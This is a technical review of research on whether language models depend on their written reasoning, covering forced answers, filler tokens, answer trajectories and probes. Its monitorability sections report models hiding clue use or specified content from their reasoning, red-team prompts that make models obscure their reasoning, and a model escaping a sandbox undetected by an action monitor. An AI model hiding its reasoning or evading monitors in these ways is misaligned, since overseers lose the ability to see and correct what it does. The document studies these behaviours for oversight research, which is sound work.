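Suppose in the bottles example the model answers 69 in 95 of 100 free runs and in 40 of 100 forced ones. The steps raise the chance of 69 from 40% to 95%, so the model partly depends on them. An experimenter who forced only one answer would have a 60% chance of concluding that the model can't do the sum without writing, and a 40% chance of concluding that it can. With 20 forced answers, the share of 69s would typically be within about 11 percentage points of the true 40%.

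Repetition doesn't help if the inserted text causes the errors. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* reports an extreme case, in which most kinds of meaningless text placed before the answer made one model much worse at multiplication. When at least a quarter of that text consisted of animal words, the model stopped following the short answer format of its examples and wrote until the server timed out. Missing steps can't explain the decline, because the model wasn't writing out its reasoning in the first place. The software running the model also mattered, since the same problems gave a baseline of 99.3% through a different service.

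One way to check for disruption is to include questions that the model should be able to answer directly. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) allows this check for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model was told to work in "immediate-recall mode" and begin its reply with the final answer. Nothing forced it to comply, but it did, using essentially no hidden reasoning tokens. It scored 100% on arithmetic and on following a chain of up to ten links, but only 31% on sudoku and 15% on KenKen, a number puzzle. All four tasks call for a very short answer. The instruction evidently didn't stop the model from giving one, so the low puzzle scores are probably due to the puzzles themselves.

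### Replacing the steps with filler

Written steps give the network extra token positions at which to compute, in addition to their content. To measure how much these positions contribute on their own, researchers have replaced the steps with filler, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300.

Let $F$ be the model's accuracy when it answers at once, $D$ its accuracy after filler and $C$ its accuracy after a chain of thought. The total gain from reasoning splits into two parts:

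$$C - F = (D - F) + (C - D)$$

The gain from extra positions is $D-F$, and the gain from the content of the steps is $C-D$. This split is valid only if the filler doesn't disrupt the model. If it does, $D$ is too low and $C-D$ overstates the gain from content.

Unlike written steps, filler tokens can't carry intermediate results back to the lower layers of an ordinary Transformer, because the next token is a dot whatever the network has computed. They let the model compute more things in parallel, but they don't let it carry out a longer chain of dependent steps.

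#### From no effect to a large one

In early tests, Lanham and colleagues replaced reasoning with dots and saw no benefit, and *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (2023) reported the same for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. In 2024, researchers showed that small transformers could learn to use filler, but only after training on worked solutions whose parts the network could compute in parallel. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reviews this history and adds that recent models benefit without such training. In one result it cites, 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that link three facts.

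Their own tests used open-weight models. The table gives some of the results.

| Task | Model | Correct without filler | Correct with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| The age at which Mozart died, plus 93 | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| The last letter of the capital of an Indian state | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| A short system of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
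| A short system of equations | Kimi K2.5, with an empty reasoning block | 31% | 46% |

Kimi K2.5 is a reasoning model, so its first score measures something close to what this report calls a forced answer. An experimenter who compared that score with the model's score after full reasoning would credit the written steps with 15 points that meaningless tokens could also produce.

Two results count against the idea that filler only signals to the model that a hard question is coming. First, filler placed before the question gave no gain. This is what we would expect if the model uses filler for computation, because a token can draw only on earlier text and so can't work on a question that comes after it. Second, dots, counting and the alphabet all worked about equally well, while scrambled sequences did worse. The effect isn't universal, though, since a 480-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gained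 4 points on the letter questions and nothing on addition.

Brauer and colleagues also used the logit lens to see what the models computed over the filler dots. This technique translates the activations at each layer and position into the tokens they most resemble. When a model added two atomic numbers, the first number appeared early in the dots, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers still appeared but their sum did not, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

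To test whether the answer depended on these values, they ran the model on one system of equations and copied its internal state at the filler positions into a run on a second system. The second run's answer changed in 35% of cases, and in 6% the model gave the first system's answer. Most of the changes only made the answer wrong, but the first system's answer also became much more likely, rising on average from about 236th to about 15th among the candidate tokens. This is hard to explain unless the filler positions held information specific to the question.

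The same method shows that when the model wrote out its steps, each intermediate value appeared in the network just before the model wrote it. With filler, the values appeared in the same order through the layers as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over more positions. The model seems to use the extra positions for its usual quick computation, which fits the idea that filler adds width and not depth.

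#### How much of the gain filler can explain

GPT-6 Astra solved 77.1% of a set of competition mathematics problems without written steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports what happened when the prompt ended with counting numbers:

| Numbers added after the question | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| 10 | +2.1 |
| 50 | +6.5 |
| 100 | +9.5 |
| 500 | +12.4 |
| 1,000 | +11.6 |

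The model scores 77.1% when it answers immediately, so written steps could add at most 22.9 points. Filler adds 12.4 points, which is at least 54% of the gain from written steps. On these problems, most of the difference in accuracy between this model's immediate and reasoned answers could come from extra computation.

Other tasks gave different results. On a hashing task that requires serial reasoning, filler added at most 4.5 points to a score of 20.4%, although there was plenty of room for improvement. On a set of numerical questions about strategic scheming, ten filler numbers lowered the score by 14.2 points. If filler restores the reasoned answer, that is good evidence that the model didn't need the content of the steps. If it doesn't, the model may have needed that content, or the filler may have interfered.

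Filler also seems to help only when the model already has some ability at the task. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, a model that scored 0% without example questions still scored 0% with every kind of filler.

### How hard a problem models can solve without writing

Models differ in which questions they need written steps to answer, and the range of such questions has shrunk quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures the difficulty of mathematics problems by how long they would take a strong competition student. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. Models the institute had tested earlier could do this only for problems of at most about 6 minutes.

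*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks, with 37 benchmarks in all. It fits a curve to the model's success rate that amounts to

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

where $t$ is the time a task takes a person, $h$ is the time horizon, at which the model succeeds half the time, and $b$ sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. One fit gives $h = 18.7$ minutes and $b = 0.554$. On this curve, the model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about a minute and a half. A horizon of 19 minutes is therefore a long way from being able to do 19-minute tasks dependably.

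The estimate also rests on a large assumption about how Astra would do on very long tasks. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to show where it starts to fail. Without any correction, the 31 short-answer benchmarks give a horizon of 2.5 hours. The figure of 18.7 minutes comes from adding ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming Astra scores zero on them. A commenter objected that the fitted curve doesn't predict those zeros. The reply was that Astra already does badly on some much shorter puzzles and would surely have failed a few very long tasks. The overall estimate is 15 to 40 minutes, though anything from 8 minutes to an hour is possible.

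The horizon varies enormously between tasks, which the averages don't show. It is about 24 minutes for competition mathematics, but 28 seconds for crosswords and 15 seconds for KenKen. KenKen requires a series of eliminations that depend on each other, so we would expect a low figure from the argument about serial steps. It is less clear why crosswords are so hard without written reasoning. The time a person needs for a task is evidently a poor guide to whether a model needs to write out its reasoning.

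Better base models account for some of the progress. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that ability without written steps improves as perplexity falls. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, here before any further training. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for a strong correlation between the two. If this holds, developers who make their models better at prediction also extend what those models can do without written steps, whether or not they intend to.

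Some changes in architecture have the same effect, according to OpenAI. draganover mentions reports that Astra is a looped transformer, a design that sends each token through some of its layers more than once. If so, Korbak and colleagues' argument that writing is necessary applies less strictly to Astra, because they assumed a fixed stack that each token passes through once. In a looped model, a result from the upper layers can go back to lower ones without the model writing it down. The number of loops would still set a limit, but a higher one. An experimenter who finds that one model needs written steps for a task can't assume that its successor will need them too.

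### When reasoning changes an answer without improving it

When reasoning changes a model's answer to a mathematics problem, the new answer can usually be scored clearly. In other areas, the model may need its reasoning steps to reach an answer that is no better than the one it gives immediately. Two studies from 2026 examine such cases.

#### How thinking affects "some" and "or"

Someone who hears "Some boys play" usually concludes that not all of them do, but in strict logic the sentence is true even if every boy plays. Similarly, people often take "A or B" to rule out both, though logic allows it. *Entertain, then Cancel* (October 2026) gave models such sentences and asked what the speaker believed. Either reading is defensible, so the study measured which one a model chose and how thinking changed the choice.

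The researchers kept each model's weights the same and varied only the amount of thinking. They switched it off, stopped it after a set number of tokens, or let it finish. The table shows how much this changed Qwen3-8B's share of everyday readings ("not all" or "not both"), compared with no thinking.

| Condition | "Some", in points | "Or", in points |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking stopped at 128 tokens | +37.2 | +4.0 |
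| Thinking stopped at 512 tokens | +5.1 | −15.2 |
| Thinking stopped at 1,024 tokens | −21.8 | −31.3 |
| Natural end | −28.2 | −36.4 |
| Natural end, compared with a forced empty block | −39.7 | −33.3 |
| Natural end, with a three-way choice | −34.0 | −13.8 |

Full thinking made the model interpret "some" and "or" more literally. Of 40 open models, 30 shifted significantly in this direction on at least one of the two words, and 4 moved the other way. GPT-5 was also more literal at high reasoning effort than at minimal effort, by 20.6 points on "some" and 18.8 on "or".

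The last two rows of the table are controls. Thinking might have made the model less inclined to say "yes" to anything, so one control offered three options without a yes or no, and the shift remained. The other replaced Qwen3's own off switch with a forced empty block, which changed the measured effect on "some" by 11.5 points. The method of preventing reasoning clearly matters, but here it matters much less than whether the model reasons.

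For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the direction of the effect depended on the question format. Thinking made it interpret "some" 21.2 points less literally with yes-or-no questions and 5.1 points more literally with the three-way choice. An experimenter who used only one format would have reported a clear effect in one direction.

Thinking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 10.7 points on figurative language and by 17.5 points on a set of indirect answers, so it hadn't made the model worse at understanding language in general. The model seems to have used its steps to check what the sentences strictly entail, which is reasonable and leads to a different answer. By the usual definition, the steps were necessary for many of the literal answers. The change would be an improvement under an answer key based on logic and a loss under one based on everyday speech.

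A single comparison can also mislead, because the effect of thinking depends on the token budget. The model read "some" less literally with 128 tokens of thinking than with none, but more literally with 1,024. At some budget in between, the two effects cancel, so an experimenter who chose that budget would find the same overall share of each reading with and without thinking, and might wrongly conclude that thinking makes no difference.

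#### Worse answers about what people believe

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning and non-reasoning models on three sets of questions about theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. The hardest set, HiToM, has stories with deceptive characters and questions about beliefs nested up to four levels deep, such as what one character thinks another thinks.

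On HiToM, Qwen3-8B scored 0.558 with reasoning off and 0.481 with it on. When the researchers stopped its reasoning at 1,500 tokens and made it answer, the score rose to 0.706. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.838 at its lowest reasoning effort and 0.693 at its highest. Gong and colleagues conclude that long reasoning hurts performance on complex questions of this type, and that a moderate amount works best.

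Part of this may simply be due to the study's output limit, which was 2,048 tokens for every model that allowed one. English text averages roughly four characters per token, so a reply would reach that limit at around 8,000 characters. DeepSeek-R1's errors on HiToM cluster in replies of 8,000 to 10,000 characters, and many of those replies may have been cut off before giving an answer. If so, stopping the reasoning at 1,500 tokens would help mainly by leaving room for an answer. The limit could also account for some of o3's decline if its hidden reasoning counted towards it.

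Results on the easier question sets are consistent with this. On ToMATO, which uses conversations and less deeply nested beliefs, limiting Qwen3-32B to 1,000 tokens raised its score only from 0.714 to 0.728, and the effort setting made almost no difference to OpenAI's models. But Qwen3-32B scored slightly higher, 0.732, with reasoning off, so reasoning brought it no benefit on that set.

Gong and colleagues also counted which questions Qwen3-32B got right in each mode. On the most deeply nested HiToM questions, both modes were right on 58, only reasoning was right on 49, and only the immediate mode was right on 39. McNemar's test gives

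$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|49-39|-1)^2}{49+39} \approx 0.92$$

which is far below the 3.84 needed for significance. Reasoning changed the outcome on 88 questions and left the total about the same. Some of those changes must be noise, especially if the model was guessing, but the pattern is what one would expect if the two modes have different weaknesses. The written steps may then be necessary for the 49 correct answers and responsible for losing the other 39.

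### Reading the steps a model needs

Whether a model needs its written steps matters to people who oversee AI systems. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines a system's monitorability as how well others can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. A chain of thought is useful evidence if the model can't do something harmful without first working it out in writing. A model that can plan the harm without writing out its reasoning may leave no trace of the plan in the text.

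METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It started from an Anthropic experiment that gave a model a question too hard for it, along with a clue to the answer. If the model answered correctly, it had presumably used the clue, and the researchers checked whether this was stated in its reasoning. The clue represented reasoning that an overseer would want to detect.

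Anthropic's clues were simple, such as a statement that a professor favours option A. A model can take that in without writing anything, so its silence about the clue says little about what happens when it has to think in writing. METR made three changes:

- It used mathematics problems with whole-number answers, which are much harder to guess than multiple-choice options, and kept only those that the model got wrong in all ten attempts.
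- It wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was a record of a code change that set the expected answer to the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002.
- It measured how well each model could solve each clue without reasoning. A clue counted as requiring a chain of thought if the model gave its solution a probability of 1% or less. The model also had to solve the clue at least 95% of the time when it could reason.

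The last of these is a no-reasoning test used to sort the material for another test. It avoids the main weakness of the argument from disagreement, because METR read the text to find out whether it was informative, rather than inferring that from the model's need for it.

METR examined 21,272 runs of Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B with clues that required reasoning. It found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed the main steps of working out the clue nor mentioned using it, and those three may have been mislabelled.

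#### What need doesn't guarantee

METR's criterion for faithfulness is generous. Suppose the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2", and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. METR counts this as faithful in a relaxed sense because the model writes out every step from clue to answer, even though it gives a false source for them. Under a strict criterion, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models weren't reliably faithful even on complex clues. A model that needs to write out a calculation can still omit or misstate its reason for doing it.

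In practice, an overseer needs to know whether someone reading the reasoning can tell that something is wrong. METR had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the reasoning without the prompt and judge whether it relied on a clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs that did and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It caught about 99% even when the models could solve the clue without reasoning. So the reasoning didn't have to be necessary for o3 to detect the use of a clue here, perhaps because a model that skips a hard problem leaves an obvious gap where the solution should be.

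Those rates would be less acceptable if misbehaviour were rare. If one run in 1,000 used a clue, the detector would flag about 38 runs that hadn't used one for each run that had, and someone would have to check them all. METR's detector could probably be improved, but a useful detector needs a low rate of false alarms as well as a low rate of missed cases.

The setup also gave the models little reason to hide their use of the clues. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time, so METR wrote an unusual prompt that pushed the models to use them. A model told to use a clue may be more likely to mention it. METR tried to address this by running a competition in which participants wrote prompts to make models obscure their reasoning. It found that its results held up against modest efforts.

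Filler also raises doubt about how METR measured whether a model needed written steps to solve a clue. METR tested whether the model could solve the clue immediately, but in the actual runs the model also wrote at length about the mathematics problem. It could have worked on the clue while writing that text, without showing any steps. The results suggest that this almost never happened in the 2025 models. The test would be worth repeating on GPT-6 Astra, which gains so much from filler, and the model could be given filler when deciding which clues it can solve without written steps.

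Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. UK AISI instructed models to leave specified content out of their reasoning, and 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures on how often models do this without instructions. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. It treats this control and the ability to do tasks without written reasoning as two imperfect indicators of monitorability, and expects both to make more intelligent models harder to monitor through their reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the UK AISI report on these tests, states that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some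 faster than anticipated.

A monitor can still watch a model's actions, but this also has limits. In another of the institute's tests, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That version had its safeguards turned off, and it refused to try in 64% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

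## Stopping the reasoning partway to find when the answer settles

Comparing an answer forced before any reasoning with one given after all of it shows whether the answer changed, but not when. To find out when, an experimenter can save a chain of thought, cut it after each sentence and force an answer from each partial text. If the forced answers match the final one from early on, the model could have stopped there and given the same answer. If they change near the end, the model still needed some of the later text.

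### From two answers to a curve

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues ran this test, which they called early answering, on a 175-billion-parameter assistant. They sampled 100 chains of thought for each multiple-choice question, cut each chain after every sentence, and recorded how often the model chose the same option as it did after the full chain. They summarised the results for each task as an area over the curve:

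$$\text{AOC} = \int_0^1 \left(1 - m(x)\right)dx$$

Here $m(x)$ is the share of answers that match the final one when the model is given a fraction $x$ of its reasoning. Suppose each chain has four sentences, and 40%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% of the answers match after zero, one, two, three and four sentences. If these points are joined with straight lines, the area between the lines and 100% is 0.30. An area of zero would mean that no answer changed.

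| Task | Area over the curve | Accuracy gained from reasoning, in points |
|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 0.44 | +15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | +1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | +4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | +2.7 |
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 0.05 | +2.3 |
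| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | +0.8 |

The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on the last three tasks. On ARC Easy the model scored 96% with or without reasoning, so the reasoning had little to change.

Lanham and colleagues used only the start of this curve to compare model sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, reasoning changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the 175-billion-parameter one. On addition problems with 2 to 16 numbers, larger models more often gave the same sum with and without reasoning, and each model did so more often on easier problems. The 13-billion-parameter size is probably not special, because when Bentham and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice comparison with other model families, the trend changed direction at about 1 billion parameters in one family and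 somewhere below 7 billion in another.

Very different patterns can produce the same area. It is 0.20 if a fifth of the answers change at the last sentence and the rest never change, but also if every answer changes once, a fifth of the way through. Similarly, a smooth average curve can hide sudden jumps at different points in different chains.

A graded measure for a single chain avoids the averaging. *LIFT* (2025) takes the answer $a$ that followed the full reasoning $r$ and computes how much its log-probability falls when step $i$ and everything after it are removed:

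$$s_i = \log p(a \mid q, r) - \log p(a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

If the answer has a probability of 95% after the full text and 55% after the first three steps, the score for step 4 is $\ln(0.95/0.55) \approx 0.55$. The score covers step 4 and all later steps together, so it can't show which of them mattered.

### Answer trajectories and the last switch

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, kept the whole series of forced answers for each chain, which they call an answer trajectory. For a chain of $n$ sentences, the trajectory is $A_0, A_1, \dots, A_n$, where $A_0$ is the answer without any reasoning and $A_i$ the answer forced after sentence $i$. The last switch is the final point at which neighbouring answers differ:

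$$t^* = \max\{\,i : A_i \neq A_{i+1}\,\}$$

An invented trajectory for a multiple-choice question shows how this works.

| Sentences kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answer | C | C | B | C | C | D | D | D | D |
| Smoothed answer | C | C | C | C | C | C | C | D | D |

The forced answer switches three times. The last switch, to D, falls between the fourth and fifth sentences, and the final three sentences don't change the answer. Datta and colleagues call the brief move to B a transient flip. Such flips are common. On problems with numeric answers, chains averaged between three and six of them, depending on the model.

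To remove the flips, they used a rule called hold-for-$k$ smoothing, which accepts a new answer only once it has appeared $k$ times in a row. The smoothed row above uses $k = 3$, which removes B but also delays the switch to D by two sentences. A change in the last two sentences of a chain would never register, so the smoothed trajectory could count as one in which the answer never changed, a problem that matters most for short chains.

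### How often the answer changes

Datta and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models and OpenAI's open-weight reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, running the latter at two effort levels. The models answered four-option multiple-choice questions, solved mathematics problems with numeric answers, wrote queries for a search tool, and chose one tool from a list. The table gives the range across the six model settings.

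| Task | Answer never switches | Answer never switches, after smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 87–99% | 96–100% |
| Writing a search query | 54–88% | 63–99.6% |
| Multiple choice | 50–68% | 59–73% |
| Numeric answer | 8–31% | 13–38% |

The results differ much more between tasks than between models. Choosing a tool seems to need almost no written reasoning, while most numeric answers change at least once. The search-query figures are harder to interpret. Datta and colleagues sampled the queries at a temperature of 0.6 and counted two as the same if their numerical representations were similar enough, so some switches could be due to chance. Smoothing also had its largest effect on this task, raising the share without a switch from 88% to 99.6% for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort. The model's reasoning here was very short, so smoothing probably missed real changes near the end.

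The study's headline figure is that Qwen3-4B's answers change in only 32% of queries, averaged over all the datasets. The detailed results for that model give 43% if the four tasks count equally, or 37% after smoothing. Weighting the tasks by their number of questions lowers these averages to 37% and 31%, so the headline figure probably uses smoothed answers and weighted tasks. Any such average depends mainly on the choice of tasks, since Qwen3-4B's smoothed figure is 1% for choosing a tool and 77% for numeric answers.

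#### How much text follows the last switch

Datta and colleagues also report that Qwen3-4B writes an average of 760 more tokens after it last switches its answer. On three harder benchmarks, 32% to 67% of the reasoning comes after that last switch.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Tokens after the last switch | Tokens after the last switch, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 5.2% | 50% | 67% |
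| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 56.1% | 46% | 60% |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 72.7% | 16% | 33% |

The range of 32% to 67% comes from the smoothed trajectories. Without smoothing, it is 16% to 50%. The averages evidently leave out questions whose answer never switched. On AIME, 27% of answers never switched, and counting all of the text on those questions would alone push the average above 16%.

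These shares need a baseline, because some text will follow the last switch even if switches occur at random points. If a chain has $m$ switches scattered evenly along its length, the expected share of text after the last one is

$$\frac{1}{m+1}$$

If switches were placed at random, the text after the last one would average half the total for one switch and a third for two. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen3-4B's smoothed trajectories with at least one switch had about 1.8 switches each. Random placement would leave between 35% and 50% of the text after the last switch, depending on how the switches are spread across questions. The measured share was 43%, so it is not evidence that these answers settled early. The same calculation gives 26% to 50% for AIME, where the measured share was 33%. On Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA-Diamond, the measured shares of 67% and 60% are higher than random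 placement can explain, so those answers tended to settle early.

However, the model was nearly always wrong on Humanity's Last Exam. An answer can stop changing because the model has solved the problem, or because it hasn't found anything better than its first guess.

### Comparing forced answers with what the text reveals

The written reasoning may not show that the answer has settled. Boppana and colleagues looked for this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, using MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions, and GPQA-Diamond. At each point in the reasoning they tried to predict the model's eventual answer in three ways:

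- They forced an answer.
- They trained a probe to predict the final answer from the model's activations up to that point.
- They gave the text so far to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked which option the author was heading for. This text reader could reply that it was too early to tell.

The probe had to combine information from many tokens. A probe that read a single position was right 32% of the time for DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux, little better than chance. An attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, was right 88% of the time. The same kind of probe trained on random labels was right only 28% of the time, so the attention probe was reading information already in the network rather than learning to solve the questions during training.

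On MMLU-Redux, forced answers and the probe predicted the final answer well from the start, while the text reader became as accurate only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three were much less accurate at first and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy and compared the slopes. For example, if forced answers improve from 90% to 95% over the whole chain while the text reader improves from 15% to 95%, the difference in slope is $0.80 - 0.05 = 0.75$.

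| Model and questions | Forced answers and text reader | Probe and text reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.505 | 0.417 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.334 | 0.435 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.185 | 0.227 |

On the harder questions, the gap almost disappears for DeepSeek-R1 but falls by only about half for GPT-OSS-120B. A gap near zero doesn't mean that the text reader does as well as the forced answer, because two curves can rise at the same rate and still be far apart.

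Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still working it out. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant. The probe assigned over 90% probability to the model's final answer from the first step, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. In another example, about printing part of a tuple in Python, the probe's answer changed at the point where the model wrote about a difference between two versions of Python.

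Two features of the setup may exaggerate how performative the reasoning is. The text reader had instructions to reply "N/A" rather than guess too early, so it would lag behind even if the text contained early clues. The models also had instructions to analyse each question step by step before answering, so a model that goes through every option after becoming confident may just be following them.

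The model changed course less often when it was confident, which we wouldn't expect if reconsidering were purely for show. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux chains, the probe's confidence started at 90% or more and never dropped below that. These chains contained about 2 changes of course per 100 steps, such as backtracking or a sudden realisation, compared with 4.5 in the others. Boppana and colleagues conclude that such changes reflect real uncertainty. That seems right for many of them, but some of those in the confident chains may be habit. Changes of course also didn't consistently come just before or just after shifts in the probe's confidence.

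Larger models settled earlier on MMLU-Redux. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, the probe was close to chance at the start and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. With the full 671-billion-parameter model, it was accurate almost immediately, probably because the larger model already knows more. Results for 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters were similar to one another, so answers didn't settle steadily earlier as model size increased.

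### Whether the content of the reasoning moves the answer

A longer partial text contains more reasoning but also more tokens, and either could change the forced answer. Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues tested which one does in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026). They cut the reasoning of three Qwen3 models and two GPT-OSS models at every tenth of its length, forced a one-letter answer each time, and repeated the test with replacement text of the same length. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond and from MMLU-Pro, a harder exam set with ten options per question.

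| Text in the reasoning block | Change in accuracy compared with no reasoning, in points |
|---|---|
| The model's own reasoning | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| Reasoning about a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

The gains came mostly from the content and order of the model's own reasoning. Random tokens made little difference, though they might have disrupted the model and hidden a small benefit of the extra positions. Shuffled reasoning kept part of the gain, perhaps because it still contained useful words or the answer itself.

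Accuracy rose fastest between 60% and 100% of the way through the reasoning. At least on these questions, that doesn't fit well with the idea that models settle on an answer early and the rest of the text only explains it. But these accuracies are averages over all the questions, and many individual answers may have settled much earlier.

Models answered 7% to 11% of GPQA-Diamond questions and 4% to 5% of MMLU-Pro questions correctly before any reasoning but incorrectly after finishing it. Shorter chains led to correct answers more often than longer ones, but models probably write more on harder questions, so this doesn't show that the extra length caused the errors.

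Partial reasoning from one model can also lead another to a wrong answer. Ballon and colleagues put partial chains from a model that had answered incorrectly into the reasoning block of a usually stronger model, then either forced an answer or let the second model continue reasoning. Given the first fifth of a GPQA-Diamond chain, the second model got 21% to 34% of these questions right when forced to answer at once and 43% to 68% when allowed to continue. Given the first four fifths, it got 16% to 25% and 26% to 50% right, respectively. A forced answer therefore shows what answer the reasoning so far leads to, but a model that can continue will often correct it.

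### Stopping early to save tokens

Developers could save computation by ending the reasoning once the answer settles. But nobody can identify the last switch until the chain is finished, so an early-exit method has to predict during the run whether the answer will change again. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, found that on mathematics tasks models typically reached their final answer after 60% of the reasoning steps, which gives a rough idea of how much computation such a method could save.

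Datta and colleagues trained a probe to estimate, after each sentence, the probability that the current forced answer is the final one. They stopped the reasoning as soon as this estimate exceeded a threshold. A lower threshold saves more tokens but stops more chains too soon. For comparison, they stopped other chains at random.

| Qwen3-4B, stopping method | Reasoning tokens saved | Accuracy lost, in points |
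|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, probe | 38% | 1.4 |
| Multiple choice, random | 40% | 4.5 |
| Multiple choice, no reasoning at all | 100% | 14.6 |
| Numeric answer, probe | 41% | 2.6 |
| Numeric answer, random | 47% | 21.8 |
| Numeric answer, no reasoning at all | 100% | 60.3 |

The probe does much better than random stopping, especially on numeric problems. The numeric results are imprecise, though, because the test set seems to have only 78 questions, judging by accuracy figures that move in steps of about 1.3 points. A probe trained on all four tasks does about as well as separate probes for each task, so the signs that an answer has settled seem to be similar across tasks.

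Boppana and colleagues used their probe both to decide when to stop the reasoning and to supply the answer. In their summary, they report saving up to 80% of tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. In their detailed results for DeepSeek-R1, the savings are 68% and 50%, with 97% of the original accuracy kept on each benchmark. The two sets of figures probably differ because they come from different thresholds. The researchers trained the probe only on MMLU-Redux, so the savings on GPQA-Diamond show that it also works on another kind of question.

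The classifier in the forecasting study decided only once, before any reasoning, whether to skip the reasoning. An early exit can also save tokens on questions that need some reasoning but not the full chain.

#### Confident wrong answers

An exit rule based on confidence depends on how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Ballon and colleagues found that models became more confident as they reasoned, whether their answers were right or wrong. The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers stayed about the same on GPQA-Diamond and shrank on MMLU-Pro.

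In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) let GPT-OSS models finish reasoning at low or medium effort, then cut off a high-effort run on the same question at the same length and compared the forced answers. The lower-effort answers were correct more often, by 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points. With a fixed limit of 512 tokens, most of the advantage came from questions where the lower-effort run had finished and the high-effort run hadn't.

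The wrong answers looked very different. In 21% to 36% of the lower-effort runs, the model gave the correct option a probability below 0.0001. In the interrupted high-effort runs this happened 0.2% to 11.7% of the time. The difference shows up in the log loss, a standard score for probabilities:

$$L = -\ln p(\text{correct option})$$

A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options has a loss of 1.4, while one that gives the correct option a probability of 0.0001 has a loss of 9.2. The high-effort runs had lower loss in all eight comparisons, although their answers were less accurate. A model that copies the conclusion of finished reasoning will be almost certain of its answer even when that conclusion is wrong. High confidence in a forced answer may therefore mean only that the text has reached a conclusion.

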